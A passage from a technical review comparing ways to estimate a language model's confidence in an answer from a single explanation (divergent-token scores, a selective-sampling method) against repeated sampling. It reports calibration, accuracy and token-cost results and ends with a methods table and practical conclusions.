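This is 0 when the distributions are the same and, measured in bits, 1 when they have no token in common. If one model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other reverses them, the divergence is 0.53. That is just above the threshold of 0.50 that the researchers chose for Qwen2.5 models. With $m$ tokens above the threshold, confidence is

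$$C = \max(0.95 - 0.09\,m,\ 0.05)$$

so three divergent tokens give 0.68, and ten or more give 0.05. A longer explanation has more places where models can diverge, so part of the signal may simply be length.

One version compares the model that wrote the explanation with a smaller one from the same family. Another uses two outside models and needs only the text, so it is the only method here suited to a commercial service that shows the whole explanation. Li and colleagues tested this version on DeepSeek-V3.2, using two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows average scores across four sets of competition problems, all computed on the same responses.

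| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Divergent-token count | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Both combined | 0.07 | 0.84 |

The combined score raises the stated confidence to the power $m + 4$, where $m$ is the number of divergent tokens. A stated 0.95 becomes 0.70 with three divergent tokens and 0.49 with ten. The stated confidence ranked answers much better than the token count did, and combining the two barely changed the result. However, asking for a confidence in the prompt lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 51.5%.

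The calibration results are less useful than they look, because Li and colleagues balanced each test set to contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on such a set, so that half the answers with that score are right. One of their Gemma models was right on 89% of its answers to MATH-500, so without the balancing, about 89% of its answers scoring 0.5 would be right. A small Qwen2.5 model was right on 9% of its answers to a competition set, so only about 9% of its answers scoring 0.5 would be right. A user would still need labelled answers to turn the count into a probability.

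The listed comparisons don't include answer agreement, although the researchers had the data for it. They drew 8 to 64 responses per problem to build their test sets.

### Sampling more only when the first explanation looks doubtful

The amount of sampling can vary from question to question. Dynamic voting, an earlier method, draws explanations until enough answers agree. In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to decide after a single explanation whether more are needed.

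After each sentence, the method computes the probability of every answer option and the average entropy of the tokens. It also measures features of the wording, such as hedges, connectives and overlap with the question, which brings the total to 32 numbers per sentence. A small neural network uses the sequence to estimate the chance that the answer is right. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, it uses dynamic voting with up to ten samples.

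As a rough estimate, a system that accepts the first explanation on 80% of questions and uses ten samples on the rest averages 2.8 samples per question, 72% fewer than ten. In experiments, the method used 71.7% fewer tokens than a vote of ten samples, and accuracy changed by −0.41 ± 0.58 percentage points. It used 36.6% fewer tokens than dynamic voting, with an accuracy change of −0.31 points. Smaller models saved less because the signals in their explanations were noisier.

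Xiong and colleagues trained the network on MedQA and applied it unchanged to MathQA (mathematics problems), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and MMLU (general questions). Only the threshold had to change between datasets. For the main model, it ranged from 0.20 on MathQA to 0.80 on MMLU, so the system would accept a MathQA answer with an estimate of 0.5 but treat an MMLU answer with the same estimate as doubtful. Setting each threshold took 500 labelled questions, and every language model needed its own network.

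The published method requires token probabilities, but they may add little to its results. Average accuracy was 81.8% at 911 tokens per question with the wording features alone, compared with 82.0% at 805 tokens with all the features. A version for services that return only text might therefore keep much of the reduction in tokens. The researchers leave that version to future work.

Only this study of the five compares how much computation a single-explanation method and repeated sampling require. However, it measures the accuracy of the chosen answers, not how well the confidence scores rank them. A wrong answer that the model would have repeated in all ten samples counts equally against both approaches.

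### The reply from those who sample

| Method | What it needs from the answering model | What else it needs | Compared with repeated sampling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling within an explanation | Token probabilities, and the ability to continue a given text | Many extra endings | Only with its own unsmoothed version |
| Uncertainty profile | The full next-token distribution, plus gradients for some features | Labelled answers | Not in the main results |
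| ChainUQ | Hidden states | Labelled answers and a judge model | Not in the main results |
| Divergent tokens, text-only version | The full explanation | Two open models and a suitable threshold | Not in the main results |
| Selective sampling | Token probabilities | Labelled answers | Yes, on accuracy and tokens |

Four of the five methods don't work with a service that returns only text. The fifth requires the original explanation, which several companies hide or summarize. Checking agreement among sampled answers works in all these cases because it requires only the final answers. The extra samples can also correct a mistake, whereas a score for one explanation can only flag it.

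Evidence also supports the worry about new kinds of question. ChainUQ ranked answers much less well on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, but so did the methods it was compared with, so the drop may be partly due to harder questions. Tan and colleagues' probe for self-consistent errors also did worse when it was trained on questions from a different set than the test questions. Counting answers requires no training, but its calibration still changes with the questions, as the unanimous medical answers showed.

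Confidence can be measured from a single response even when only the model's text is available. In Wang and Zhang's benchmark, one response stating probabilities for several candidate answers did about as well as the semantic entropy of five samples, though averaging five such responses did better.

For users who can see only the model's text and have no labelled answers, stated probabilities are the method best supported by the evidence, averaged over a few samples when the budget allows. Users who run an open model on one kind of problem, and have past answers already marked, have more reason to use the signals in a single explanation, especially on mathematics. The best-tested way for them to save money is to sample again only when the first explanation looks doubtful. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, more samples won't reveal the error, but a detector trained on hidden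 states has some chance of detecting it.
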